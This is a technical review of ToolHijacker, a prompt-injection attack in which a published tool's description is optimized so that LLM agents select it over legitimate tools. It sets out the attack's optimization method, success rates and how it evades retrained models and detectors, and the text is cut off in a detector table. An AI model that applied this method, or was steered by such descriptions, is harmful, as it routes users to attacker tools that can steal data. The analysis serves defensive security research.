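# ToolHijacker: prompt injection against tool selection in LLM agents

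## How agents choose tools and how ToolHijacker exploits the choice

ToolHijacker is an attack on AI agents that choose their own software tools. The attacker publishes a single tool and words its description so that, when users ask for a certain kind of help, the agent picks it over legitimate tools that do the same job. Shi, Yuan and colleagues introduced the attack in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) and presented it at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026.

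An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to a program that runs tools for it. The model itself only produces text. When that text names a tool and supplies the inputs, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A tool can be almost any piece of software, such as a web search, a database query or a function that sends email. Shi and colleagues divide an agent's work into planning the task, selecting a tool and calling it. Their attack targets the selection step.

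The model chooses a tool by reading its tool document, a short text that gives the tool's name, a description of what it does, and interface details such as the inputs it takes. The tool's developer writes this text, and the model does not inspect the tool's code before choosing. An agent's tool library is the set of tool documents it can choose from. Earlier research indicates that selection depends mostly on the name and the description, so ToolHijacker does not manipulate the interface details.

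Many tool documents now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as a replacement for custom-built connections between AI systems and data sources. A developer wraps a tool or data source in an MCP server, and any application that supports the protocol can connect to it. Under the MCP specification, the application requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, an optional free-text description and a schema of the expected inputs for each one. The model can then find and call tools on its own. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), so a stranger's tool document can easily appear alongside documents from companies the user trusts.

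That matters because an LLM receives its instructions and its data as one run of text, and nothing in the text reliably marks where the instructions stop. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the model will read as data, such as a web page or a tool document, to steer the model away from what its user wanted. The crudest injections are bare commands. A tool description made up only of a command does not resemble anything a user would ask for, so the agent's search rarely finds it.

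### Two-step tool selection

A large tool library takes up too much of a model's input, and models choose worse when given too many options. A common solution is to search the library first and then have the model choose from the results. In an example from Shi and colleagues' conference slides, a user wants a New Year's gift under $80 with a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The search returns three tool documents, for a gift finder, a product comparison tool and a product search tool. The LLM reads them and picks the product search tool.

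Formally, let $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ be the tool library and $q$ the task description, meaning one user's wording of a task. A retriever turns texts into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It has one encoder for task descriptions, $f_q$, and one for tool documents, $f_d$, and it returns the $k$ documents that score highest:

$$D_k = \text{Top-}k_{\,d_j \in D}\big(Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d_j))\big)$$

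$Sim$ is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. The LLM, $E$, then receives the request and the $k$ documents in a single prompt:

$$E(p_{\text{header}} \oplus q \oplus d_1 \oplus \dots \oplus d_k \oplus p_{\text{trailer}}) = o_{d^*}$$

Here $\oplus$ joins pieces of text, and $o_{d^*}$ is the output that names the selected tool, $d^*$. The header is an instruction to choose the most suitable tool. The trailer comes after the tool documents, repeats the task and restricts the output to a single tool name. Repeating the instruction after untrusted text is a known, mild precaution against prompt injection. A tool's developer can therefore influence the outcome twice with the same few sentences, once through the embedding and once when the LLM reads them.

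Current products also search for tools, though often by different methods. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude searches tool names, descriptions and arguments using text patterns or BM25, a standard formula for ranking keyword matches. It gets up to five results by default and selects among them. Tool search is on by default, with some exceptions, in Anthropic's kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a preview feature that also matches words and returns five results. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a version for GPT-5.4 and later in which the model first sees names and descriptions, then uses them to decide what to load. The method closest to the retriever above is in Visual Studio Code, where GitHub's Copilot assistant compares the embedding of a request with the embeddings of all available tools. When there are few tools, there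 may be no search. According to GitHub, the command-line version of Copilot loads every tool when there are fewer than roughly 30.

The search-then-choose pattern is common, but an embedding retriever is only one way to search, and it is the only one Shi and colleagues tested. A description tuned to be similar to users' requests would probably do well in a keyword search too, though this is an inference. Anthropic advises developers to include the words users use for their tasks in tool descriptions, which is a legitimate form of the same optimization.

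### The no-box setting

Suppose an attacker wants to capture requests for weather forecasts. Forecasting the weather is the target task, and the different ways users might ask for it are the task descriptions $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_m\}$. The more of these descriptions lead the agent to pick the malicious tool, the more successful the attack.

The attacker knows the target task and the standard format of a tool document, which tool platforms publish for developers. The attacker can also put a tool on a public hub that accepts outside submissions, and Shi and colleagues name Hugging Face Hub, Apify and PulseMCP as examples. The attacker cannot see how users word their requests, what the tool library contains, the value of $k$, which documents the retriever returns, or the internals of the retriever and the LLM. The attacker also cannot send test queries to either model. This restriction separates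 the no-box setting from the black-box setting, in which an attacker cannot see inside a system but can query it.

ToolHijacker depends on two assumptions. The first is that the malicious tool gets into the target's tool library. An attacker can list the tool on a hub, but somebody must still install it or let the agent draw on the hub, and ToolHijacker's optimization doesn't help with that step. Shi and colleagues also assume that an agent runs whatever tool it has selected without further verification, which lets the tool steal data or return false results. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but the recommendation isn't binding, and a user who sees a plausible tool name in a confirmation box may well approve it.

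The attacker cannot access the target system, so they build an imitation of it from shadow components. An LLM generates shadow task descriptions, $Q' = \{q'_1, \dots, q'_{m'}\}$, all worded differently from those in $Q$. It also generates shadow tool documents, $D'$, some relevant to the target task and some not. The attacker completes the imitation with a shadow retriever $f'$ and a shadow LLM $E'$, both of which they can access. The imitation can be very small. For each target task, Shi and colleagues used five shadow task descriptions, each with four shadow tool documents to compete against the attacker's. The attacker relies on a tool description that is selected in the imitation also being selected in the real system. Shi and colleagues argue that this is likely because different embedding models learn overlapping patterns of meaning, and because LLMs train on overlapping data by similar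 methods and so respond similarly to the same manipulation.

### What the malicious description must achieve

Write $d_t$ for the malicious tool document and $o_t$ for the output that selects it. The attacker wants the document that solves

$$\max_{d_t} \frac{1}{m'} \sum_{i=1}^{m'} \mathbb{I}\Big(E'\big(q'_i, \text{Top-}k'(q'_i; D' \cup \{d_t\})\big) = o_t\Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $k'$ is the length of the shortlist in the imitation. The expression is the share of shadow task descriptions for which the malicious tool gets onto the shortlist and the shadow LLM then chooses it.

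The same share, measured on the real target with task descriptions that the attacker has never seen, is the attack success rate (ASR). Shi and colleagues calculate it from 100 task descriptions per target task. They also report the attack hit rate (AHR), the share of task descriptions for which the malicious tool is among the $k$ retrieved:

$$\text{AHR@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{a-hit}(q_i, k)$$

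where $\text{a-hit}$ is 1 if the shortlist for $q_i$ contains $d_t$ and 0 if it does not. By default $k$ is 5. An agent cannot select a tool that its retriever left out, so the ASR can never exceed the AHR. Neither figure measures harm. A success means that the agent named the malicious tool, and what the tool would then have done is a separate matter.

The maximization is hard to carry out directly. Machine learning usually improves something by following a gradient, the direction in which a slight change helps most, but text can only change in discrete steps, such as replacing one word with another. The cut-off at $k'$ adds to the difficulty because a document ranked just below it scores zero, the same as one ranked last. The indicator also gives the same zero whether the LLM almost chose the tool or was far from choosing it. With five shadow task descriptions, the whole expression can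 take only six values, so most edits don't change it, and a search that accepts only improvements easily gets stuck on a mediocre text.

ToolHijacker writes the description in two parts, $R \oplus S$, and optimizes them one after the other. $R$ is meant to get the tool's document retrieved, and $S$ to get the tool selected. The division comes from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on systems that answer questions from a document collection. The attacker writes the tool's name by hand and keeps it short and clear.

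For $R$, the objective is the average similarity between the description and the shadow task descriptions:

$$\max_{R} \frac{1}{m'} \sum_{i=1}^{m'} Sim\big(f'(q'_i), f'(R \oplus S)\big)$$

At this stage $S$ is still in its initial wording. Once $R$ is settled, $S$ gets its own objective:

$$\max_{S} \frac{1}{m'} \sum_{i=1}^{m'} \mathbb{I}\Big(E'\big(q'_i, \tilde{D}^{(i)} \cup \{d_t(S)\}\big) = o_t\Big)$$

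The set $\tilde{D}^{(i)}$ holds $k'-1$ shadow tool documents, and $d_t(S)$ is the malicious document containing the current version of $S$. The formula omits the retriever. The attacker places the malicious document on every shortlist and optimizes $S$ only to influence the LLM's choice, which makes the problem tractable. The drawback, at least in theory, is that the selection objective doesn't penalize an $S$ whose wording makes the whole description less similar to users' requests and so partly undoes the effect of $R$.

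One of the target tasks is to find space-related images, with a tool library taken from MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 benign tools. A typical task description asks for high-resolution pictures of Saturn's rings for an astronomy presentation. Shi and colleagues list five benign tools that can do the job, including a NASA tool and a general image search, and with $k = 5$ those five could fill the shortlist. $R$ therefore has to bring the malicious document closer to the request than at least one of them, whether the user asks for Saturn's rings, a nebula or something else in space. $S$ then has to get the LLM to choose the malicious tool over up to four benign tools that suit the request.

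### The gradient-free version

One version of the attack needs only an LLM that takes text and returns text. To write $R$, the attacker gives an LLM the shadow task descriptions and asks it for a general description of a tool that would serve them all. The attacker then uses this description without searching for a better one. The method relies on a description of what a tool does already being similar in meaning to a request for it.

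$S$ takes more effort to write. An "attacker LLM" starts from a plain sentence and writes $B$ variants. The shadow LLM tries each variant on every shadow task description, and a script counts how often its output names the malicious tool. The search ends if a variant gets the malicious tool named all $m'$ times. Otherwise, the procedure keeps the $W$ best variants, and the attacker LLM uses their scores and the shadow LLM's replies to write new ones. If the rounds run out, the best variant so far becomes the starting point for another series of rounds, built around the next shadow task description. This tree-like search follows a known method for jailbreaking chatbots.

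In the main experiments $B$ was 2, $W$ was 10 and the limit was 10 rounds, but the search seldom needed that many rounds. By the paper's formula, each round takes $B + B \times m'$ queries, here two to write the variants and ten to test them. On the space-images task the search used 12 queries, so the first round must have produced a variant that won all five times. The average is about 18 queries for $S$ plus one for $R$, so the computation required is not an obstacle for an attacker.

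### The gradient-based version

The gradient-based version changes individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, which requires shadow models whose internals the attacker can access. $R$ starts as the gradient-free text. HotFlip, an existing technique, then uses the shadow retriever's gradients to find token replacements that raise the average similarity.

For $S$, the method swaps the all-or-nothing indicator for a probability:

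$$\max_{S} \prod_{i=1}^{m'} E'\big(o_t \mid p_{\text{header}} \oplus q'_i \oplus d^{(i)}_1 \oplus \dots \oplus d^{(i)}_{k'-1} \oplus d_t(S) \oplus p_{\text{trailer}}\big)$$

This is the probability that the shadow LLM produces the desired output for every shadow task description. Unlike the indicator, it registers an edit that makes the desired output only slightly more likely, and so the attacker has a gradient to follow. In practice the procedure minimizes a loss with three terms. Let $x^{(i)}$ be everything in the $i$-th prompt apart from $S$, and let $T_1, \dots, T_\gamma$ be the tokens of $S$:

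$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log E'(o_t \mid x^{(i)}, S)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log E'(d_{t\_name} \mid x^{(i)}, S)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma} \log E'(T_j \mid x^{(i)}_{1:h_i}, T_1, \dots, T_{j-1})$$

The alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_1$, falls as the complete desired output becomes more probable; that probability is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, each given the ones before it. The consistency loss, $\mathcal{L}_2$, looks only at the malicious tool's name, $d_{t\_name}$, and so puts extra weight on the part of the output that decides the matter. $\mathcal{L}_3$ is the perplexity loss. It measures how surprising the tokens of $S$ are to a language model that has read the prompt up to the point $h_i$ where $S$ begins, and it holds the optimization back from drifting into gibberish. (The paper prints the target's $E$ in this last formula, but an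 attacker in the no-box setting could only use the shadow LLM.) The total, summed over all shadow task descriptions, is

$$\min_{S} \sum_{i=1}^{m'} \big(\mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_2 + \beta \mathcal{L}_3\big)$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in the experiments.

The optimizer comes from JudgeDeceiver, an earlier attack on LLMs that grade answers. It moves the malicious document to different positions on the shortlist so that $S$ does not depend on one position, and it adds the shadow task descriptions gradually to keep the process stable. Optimizing $S$ takes about eight hours on one data-center GPU.

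The attack rarely succeeds without the perplexity loss, even though that loss has a small weight. On the space-images task, with GPT-4o as the target's LLM, the ASR was 95% with all three terms, 54% without the alignment loss, 56% without the consistency loss and 5% without the perplexity loss. Shi and colleagues think this is because the target LLM treats an unreadable $S$ as anomalous.

They also tested on this task what each part of the description contributes by itself:

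| Version | Text in the description | AHR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free | $R$ and $S$ | 100% | 99% |
| Gradient-free | $R$ only | 100% | 5% |
| Gradient-free | $S$ only | 65% | 63% |
| Gradient-based | $R$ and $S$ | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient-based | $R$ only | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient-based | $S$ only | 99% | 16% |

An $R$ without an $S$ is in effect an ordinary tool description. The retriever always finds it, but the LLM almost always chooses a competitor. The gradient-free $S$ without $R$ reached the shortlist in 65% of cases, and the LLM chose it in 63% of all cases, so it nearly always won once shortlisted. The gradient-based $S$ without $R$ reached the shortlist 99% of the time, which the authors attribute to the optimization filling it with words about the target task, yet the LLM chose it in only 16% of cases. They do not explain this low rate. It is probably a result of the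 method, since the optimizer tuned $S$ token by token with $R$ directly in front of it, and much of the effect may depend on that context.

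## Results on agents without added defenses

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two public tool collections. MetaTool has 199 benign tool documents from OpenAI's plugins for ChatGPT. ToolBench, which draws on the software interface marketplace RapidAPI, has 9,650 benign tool documents after the authors removed duplicates and tools with empty descriptions. For each collection, they chose ten target tasks, such as planning a trip or checking air quality, and prepared 100 descriptions of each task. Each version of the attack produced one malicious document per task. The authors added that single document to the library and counted how often the agent picked it.

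The main tests paired eight LLMs with an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, as the retriever. Three open retrievers were used only on the space-images task. With no malicious tool in the library, the agents chose a suitable tool at least 98% of the time on MetaTool and between 87% and 98% of the time on ToolBench.

### Success rates by model

Shi and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2025 with seven tasks per collection, and later increased the number to ten. The breakdown by model below uses the seven-task results, except for the last row, which gives the ten-task scores for GPT-4o. Those scores differ from the earlier ones by about three percentage points at most. Every figure is an ASR averaged over tasks.

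| Target LLM | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.0% | 99.7% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 100% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.1% | 96.1% | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
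| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 91.6% | 78.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 91.9% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o, ten tasks | 96.7% | 92.2% | 88.2% | 83.9% |

Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant model overall, but it still picked the malicious tool at least 70% of the time. Three other models did slightly better than Haiku against the gradient-free version on ToolBench. The authors credit Haiku with higher security, but their further tests make it doubtful that this is a general property of the model. On the space-images task, the gradient-free attack reached 100% on Haiku with five of the eight shadow LLMs they tried.

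The paper also reports that the gradient-free version does better on closed models and the gradient-based version on open ones. That holds for most of the table, but all four open models are Meta's Llamas, and the gradient-based version optimized $S$ on Llama 3 8B. The pattern may therefore have more to do with how closely the models are related than with whether they are open. The results for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B also make the attack look slightly stronger than it is, because both models served as shadow LLMs as well as targets. In those cases the attacker had in effect optimized against the target model, which isn't guaranteed in the no-box setting.

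An ASR mixes failures of retrieval with failures of selection, and the AHR allows us to separate them. On ToolBench with ten tasks, the retriever put the gradient-free document on the shortlist for 96.1% of task descriptions, and GPT-4o selected it for 88.2%. Since an agent can only select a tool that is on the shortlist,

$$P(\text{selected} \mid \text{retrieved}) = \frac{\text{ASR}}{\text{AHR}} = \frac{0.882}{0.961} \approx 0.92$$

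GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in about 92% of the cases where the retriever returned it. Picking at random from five documents would give 20%. For the gradient-based version, the figure was about 86% (83.9% divided by 97.8%). The retriever returned the gradient-based document slightly more often, but GPT-4o chose it less often when it was retrieved.

These averages are less precise than 1,000 task descriptions per collection would suggest. Each version of the attack used only ten malicious documents per collection, and the 100 results for each document are hardly independent, because a document that works for one request about air quality will probably work for another.

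### Comparison with earlier attacks

Shi and colleagues compared ToolHijacker with seven existing prompt injection attacks, using GPT-4o as the target LLM. Five of the seven are manual. In the naive attack, the whole tool description is an order to output the malicious tool's name. "Escape characters" puts line breaks or tabs before the order to separate it from the surrounding text. "Context ignore" includes an order to disregard earlier instructions, and "fake completion" includes a statement that the task is already done. The combined attack uses all of these together.

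None of the five attacks did well. With ten tasks, Shi and colleagues report 6.0% on MetaTool and 24.8% on ToolBench for the naive attack, and 14.5% and 23.0% for fake completion. In the seven-task results, escape characters did best, at 32.1% and 29.7%, while the combined attack reached 11.6% and 15.6%. They attribute the low scores to retrieval, because a bare command seldom reaches the shortlist. This is surely part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the naive attack did four times better on ToolBench, where it competed with almost fifty times as many tools.

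ToolHijacker borrows from the two automated baselines, JudgeDeceiver and PoisonedRAG. JudgeDeceiver, which uses gradients to build a text that an LLM judge will prefer, addresses only the selection step and scored 30.2% on MetaTool and 26.4% on ToolBench. PoisonedRAG aims both to get a planted text retrieved and to steer the LLM's answer. It was the strongest baseline, scoring 39.3% on MetaTool and 58.3% on ToolBench, compared with 96.7% and 88.2% for the gradient-free version of ToolHijacker. PoisonedRAG normally plants several texts for each question, so a test built around a single tool document may not suit it.

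The margin over PoisonedRAG on ToolBench is also less certain than the final figures suggest. In the seven-task version of the paper, PoisonedRAG scored 80.0%, five points behind the gradient-free attack. In the final version, which has three more tasks, its average fell to 58.3% and the gap grew to thirty points. If the original seven tasks and their malicious documents stayed the same, PoisonedRAG must have averaged about 8% on the three new tasks. On MetaTool the lead was large in both versions.

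The gradient-free search for $S$ starts from the same plain command that makes up the naive attack, but none of the seven baselines pairs that unimproved command with ToolHijacker's own $R$. This comparison would have been useful because it would separate the benefit of the search from the benefit of attaching a command to a description that the retriever can find.

### What the success depends on

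To find out which parts of the attack matter, the authors varied one part at a time, mostly on the space-images task with GPT-4o. Removing $S$ or the perplexity loss had the largest effects, as described earlier. The results also indicate that ToolHijacker does not win simply by describing its tool more fully than benign tool documents do, though many of those are terse (the gift finder in the authors' slides has a five-word description). The gradient-free $R$ is a full and relevant description, but on its own it won only 5% of the time.

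**Length of the shortlist.** With a shortlist of one tool ($k = 1$), the gradient-free attack had an AHR and an ASR of 89%. The two are equal because the LLM had only one tool to choose from. The malicious document was therefore the closest match in the library for 89% of requests. Once $k$ exceeded 3, the AHR stayed at 100%, and the ASR settled at 99% for the gradient-free version and around 96% for the gradient-based one.

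The length of the attacker's own practice shortlist, $k'$, matters more. When the authors optimized $S$ against a single competitor ($k' = 2$) and then lengthened the target's shortlist ($k$) from one document to five, the ASR fell by 16 points for the gradient-free version and 50 points for the gradient-based one, so an $S$ optimized against one competitor does not reliably beat four. This drop disappeared when $k'$ was 5 or more. An attacker who doesn't know $k$ can therefore practice on a longer list. With $k' = 2$ and $k = 5$, planting a second malicious tool raised the ASR of both versions by 24 points.

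The gradient-free version scored at least 92% even with one shadow task description. The gradient-based version scored 32% with one and 98% with seven, presumably because optimizing token by token on a single description produces text that fits little besides that description.

**Choice of models.** The gradient-free attack averaged between 94.8% and 99.5% across the eight target LLMs, depending on which of eight shadow LLMs tested the variants. The choice of attacker LLM, which wrote the variants, made a larger difference, with an average of 69% for Llama 2 7B and 99% for GPT-4o. Of the two shadow LLMs tried with the gradient-based attack, Llama 2 7B gave an average of 81.4% and Llama 3 8B gave 96.5%. The lowest single result was 34%, for an $S$ optimized on Llama 2 7B and used against Llama 3 70B.

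*ToolFlood* (2026), a paper on a related attack against retrieval, cites ToolHijacker as evidence that a mismatch between shadow and target LLM can lower the success rate. The 34% result supports that reading, but the other results don't follow a simple rule about similarity between models. The same $S$ from Llama 2 7B scored 98% on GPT-3.5, which comes from another company, and 95% on Llama 3.3 70B. The gradient-free attack on GPT-3.5 did worse with GPT-3.5 itself as the shadow LLM (87%) than with Llama 3.3 70B (100%). Transfer works well on average, but nobody can yet predict where it will fail.

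Retrievers made little difference. The malicious document reached the shortlist every time with all four, and the ASR never fell below 95%.

The gradient-free attack's success rate fell as the tool library grew, from 95.8% with 2,500 ToolBench tools to 92.8% with 7,500 and 88.2% with the full library. The decline is small given that the attacker had only one document in the library at every size.

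**Other requests.** The authors also gave the agent 900 requests from the nine other MetaTool tasks while the space-images tool was in the library. The gradient-free tool reached the shortlist for two of them, and the agent never selected it. The gradient-based tool reached the shortlist for 36, and the agent selected it once. An agent under attack would therefore behave normally almost all the time, which makes the attack harder to notice. However, most of the nine tasks, such as those about investments, workouts and board games, are unrelated to pictures of space, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would select the tool for similar requests, such as one for photographs of the night sky over a city.

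### Cost

The gradient-free version needs less computation. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports an outside test in which optimization took an average of 249 seconds per task. The gradient-based version takes eight hours of GPU time for $S$ and about another minute for $R$. Against GPT-4o, the gradient-free version scored higher on both collections. The gradient-based version has an advantage mainly against the Llama models.

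### Limits of the test design

The eight target LLMs date from 2023 and 2024, and agents now run on far more capable models. Newer models can still be vulnerable. In tests by Dai and colleagues, ToolHijacker scored between 43% and 89% on four LLMs it had not been optimized for, including GPT-5.

The prompt in Shi and colleagues' tests also requires the LLM to choose exactly one tool from the shortlist. The LLM cannot answer from its own knowledge, ask the user a question or call several tools in turn, all of which real agents do. This matters most on ToolBench, where some task descriptions combine many needs. One is a request for help with virtual phone numbers, bulk text messages, shortened links, number verification and delivery tracking. No benign tool on the shortlist does all of that, so a malicious tool described as a general solution has an advantage that it would lose if the agent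 could split the job between specialized tools.

Dai and colleagues used a less restrictive prompt, which lets the agent reply without a tool. They optimized ToolHijacker on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on the same model with a choice of ten tools. It scored 75.2% on a set of tools from real MCP servers and 83.0% on MetaTool, where Shi and colleagues' seven-task results give 99.7% for the same model. The longer tool list explains little of the gap on MetaTool, because the score with five tools was only 84.4%. The option to reply without a tool may explain some of it. But the comparison is rough, because the tasks and implementation also differed and Dai and colleagues were testing ToolHijacker against a competing attack of their own.

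Shi and colleagues did not run any tools in their tests. *MalTool* (2026), a study of the code inside malicious tools, describes the ways such code causes harm as largely unexplored. The tests also did not include a user who could refuse the selected tool, as some applications allow. The coding agent Cline, for example, shows the user the selected tool and its description before running it, and a user who sees an instruction to the model in the description might well decline.

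The ablations mostly use the space-images task, where the full attack succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. They show clearly what breaks the attack on that task, but are less informative about tasks where it succeeds less often. A choice of shadow LLM or shortlist length that hardly matters when the success rate is near 100% could matter much more when the rate is lower.

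## Results against StruQ, SecAlign, detectors and human reviewers

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker against six defenses. StruQ and SecAlign retrain the LLM to resist injected instructions, and the other four examine tool documents and flag suspicious ones. Six people also tried to spot the malicious documents by reading them. Almost none of these methods worked, although a later outside test found that a simple LLM-based detector catches most of ToolHijacker's descriptions.

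### How StruQ and SecAlign train a model

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates instructions from data in the model's input. A program in front of the model uses reserved tokens to mark where each part begins, and it deletes those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow only instructions in the instruction part. Half of the training examples are ordinary. In the other half, if an example includes data, that data also contains an instruction from another, randomly chosen example, sometimes preceded by a fake response to suggest that the first task is finished. The model is still trained to answer the original instruction.

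With the defense in place, no manual attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on Llama 7B or Mistral 7B, but an automated attack that used the model's gradients succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Tree of Attacks, the automated search method that ToolHijacker's gradient-free version follows, succeeded 9% and 36% of the time, respectively.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also show the model what a wrong answer looks like. Each attacked input $x$ comes with a response $y_w$ to the legitimate instruction and a response $y_l$ to the injected one. For any response $y$, let $g(y)$ be the change that the training has made to its log-probability:

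$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the model assigned before this training. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant (unrelated to the $\beta$ in ToolHijacker's loss). The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to $y_l$. StruQ's training only raises the probability of $y_w$, which can leave $y_l$ fairly likely.

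The SecAlign paper tested its defense on five models. On the two that already followed instructions well, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 1% and 8% of the time with SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which text returned by one tool contains an instruction to call a malicious one, SecAlign cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 75.9% to zero.

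### ToolHijacker against the retrained models

SecAlign hardly stopped ToolHijacker, although these results might suggest it would. The table shows the ASR and how often the agent chose a suitable benign tool while under attack.

| Defense | Tool collection | Gradient-free: ASR | Gradient-free: suitable tool | Gradient-based: ASR | Gradient-based: suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | MetaTool | 99.6% | 0.3% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
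| StruQ | ToolBench | 90.8% | 5.7% | 92.1% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign | MetaTool | 97.5% | 2.5% | 92.1% | 7.4% |
| SecAlign | ToolBench | 86.9% | 8.2% | 84.6% | 11.3% |

Neither StruQ nor SecAlign changes the retriever, so the malicious document reached the shortlist as often as it did without them. On ToolBench, when the malicious tool was shortlisted, the SecAlign model chose it about 90% of the time under the gradient-free attack and 87% under the gradient-based one.

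It is hard to tell how much protection the training added. Shi and colleagues say that they used the fine-tuned models provided with StruQ and SecAlign, but not which ones. They report that SecAlign lowered the ASR more than StruQ did, and that both helped more on ToolBench. Their baseline is the LLM "without any fine-tuning". Taken literally, that would be a poor baseline for StruQ, because StruQ starts from models that have not yet learned to follow instructions.

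Shi and colleagues also give no accuracy for the retrained models without an attack. Results from a small model that chooses tools badly would be weak evidence about the defense. On ToolBench, when the retrained models avoided the malicious tool, they chose a suitable one only 52% to 73% of the time. The undefended agents in the ten-task tests chose a suitable tool at least 90% of the time when there was no attack. The comparison is loose, since the requests on which an attack fails may be unusual, and Shi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to refusals. Still, the retrained models may have been weak at choosing tools to begin with.

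It is also unclear how the prompt was divided for StruQ and SecAlign. Both defenses expect an instruction followed by data, but the tool-selection prompt has instructions before and after the tool documents, and Shi and colleagues do not say how they split it. The model's training would have taught it to obey the documents if they were in the instruction part, or to ignore the closing instruction if that was in the data part. The SecAlign paper warns that its method applies only where the input clearly separates instructions from data.

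### Why the training has so little effect

Shi and colleagues attribute this to their tool documents containing no jarring or obvious instructions, only text about the task and the tool. Their own method gives reason to doubt that explanation, because the gradient-free search starts from a direct order and the guidance for the attacker LLM calls for firm wording and emphasis on key words. In an example from Dai and colleagues' re-run of the attack, an order to choose the tool follows an ordinary sentence about its function. According to *ToolFlood*, ToolHijacker's descriptions typically resemble prompt injections. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead classes ToolHijacker among attacks that mislead without explicit instructions, which fits $R$ much better than $S$.

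A more convincing explanation is that the instruction in $S$ fits the task. In StruQ's and SecAlign's training, the injected instruction is unrelated to the task, so following it produces a visibly wrong answer. In tool selection, the model is supposed to output the name of a tool, and following $S$ produces exactly that. The model also can't ignore the tool descriptions, because it has nothing else to base its choice on. A model can learn not to follow instructions in data and still be unable to tell which claims about a tool are true.

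This would explain why SecAlign stopped the attacks in InjecAgent, which divert the agent to an action the user never requested, but did not stop ToolHijacker. It also fits the StruQ results, where Tree of Attacks reached only 9% and 36% even though it could query the retrained models, while ToolHijacker exceeded 90% without any access to its target. The search methods are similar, so the difference is probably due to the task.

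Orders in a tool's description may still matter a great deal. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) includes a small exploratory test of an LLM router, a model that decides which tools an agent gets to see. When a poisoned tool's description ordered the router to select it for every task, the router exposed the tool in all 39 tasks. It never exposed the tool with either of two softer phrasings. A similar comparison on a SecAlign model would help show whether the order or the promotional wording gets past SecAlign's training.

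Shi and colleagues consider their results consistent with *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) by Jia, Shao and colleagues. As they summarize it, that paper found that StruQ and SecAlign reduce a model's general ability to follow instructions and remain vulnerable to strong attacks tailored to them. The two papers share an author, Neil Gong, so the agreement is not fully independent. The developers of both defenses reported small losses in usefulness, such as a drop of two to three points for SecAlign on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, SecAlign's developers tested usefulness with one instruction per input and say they are unsure what happens with several, as in tool selection.

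*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) presents a successor to SecAlign that varies where the injected instruction appears and uses the model's own answers as training examples. Varying the position could help, since a malicious tool document can appear anywhere on the shortlist. But the injected instruction still comes from an unrelated example, so the training doesn't cover a tool description that promotes its own tool. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tested this defense.

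### Automated detectors

The four detectors in Shi and colleagues' tests use two basic ideas. One is known-answer detection, which asks an LLM to repeat a secret phrase and places the suspect text after that instruction. If the phrase is missing from the reply, the text has presumably diverted the model, so the detector flags it. DataSentinel is a stronger version that fine-tunes the detecting LLM using a game-theoretic method.

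The other two detectors measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average in ToolHijacker's perplexity loss, calculated for the document alone. A detector flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Shi and colleagues set the threshold using 100 benign documents to keep the false alarm rate near a chosen limit, such as 1%. The windowed version calculates perplexity for short stretches of text and flags the whole document if any stretch exceeds the threshold, so it can catch a few strange words in an otherwise normal description.

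The table shows each detector's miss rate (the share of malicious documents it passed as benign) and false-alarm rate (the share of benign documents it flagged).

| Detector | Tool collection | Missed, gradient-free | Missed, gradient-based | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | MetaTool | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer | ToolBench | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| DataSentinel | MetaTool | 100% | 90% | 0% |
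| DataSentinel | ToolBench | 100% | 90% | 2.61% |
| Perplexity | MetaTool | 100% | 80% | 1.01% |
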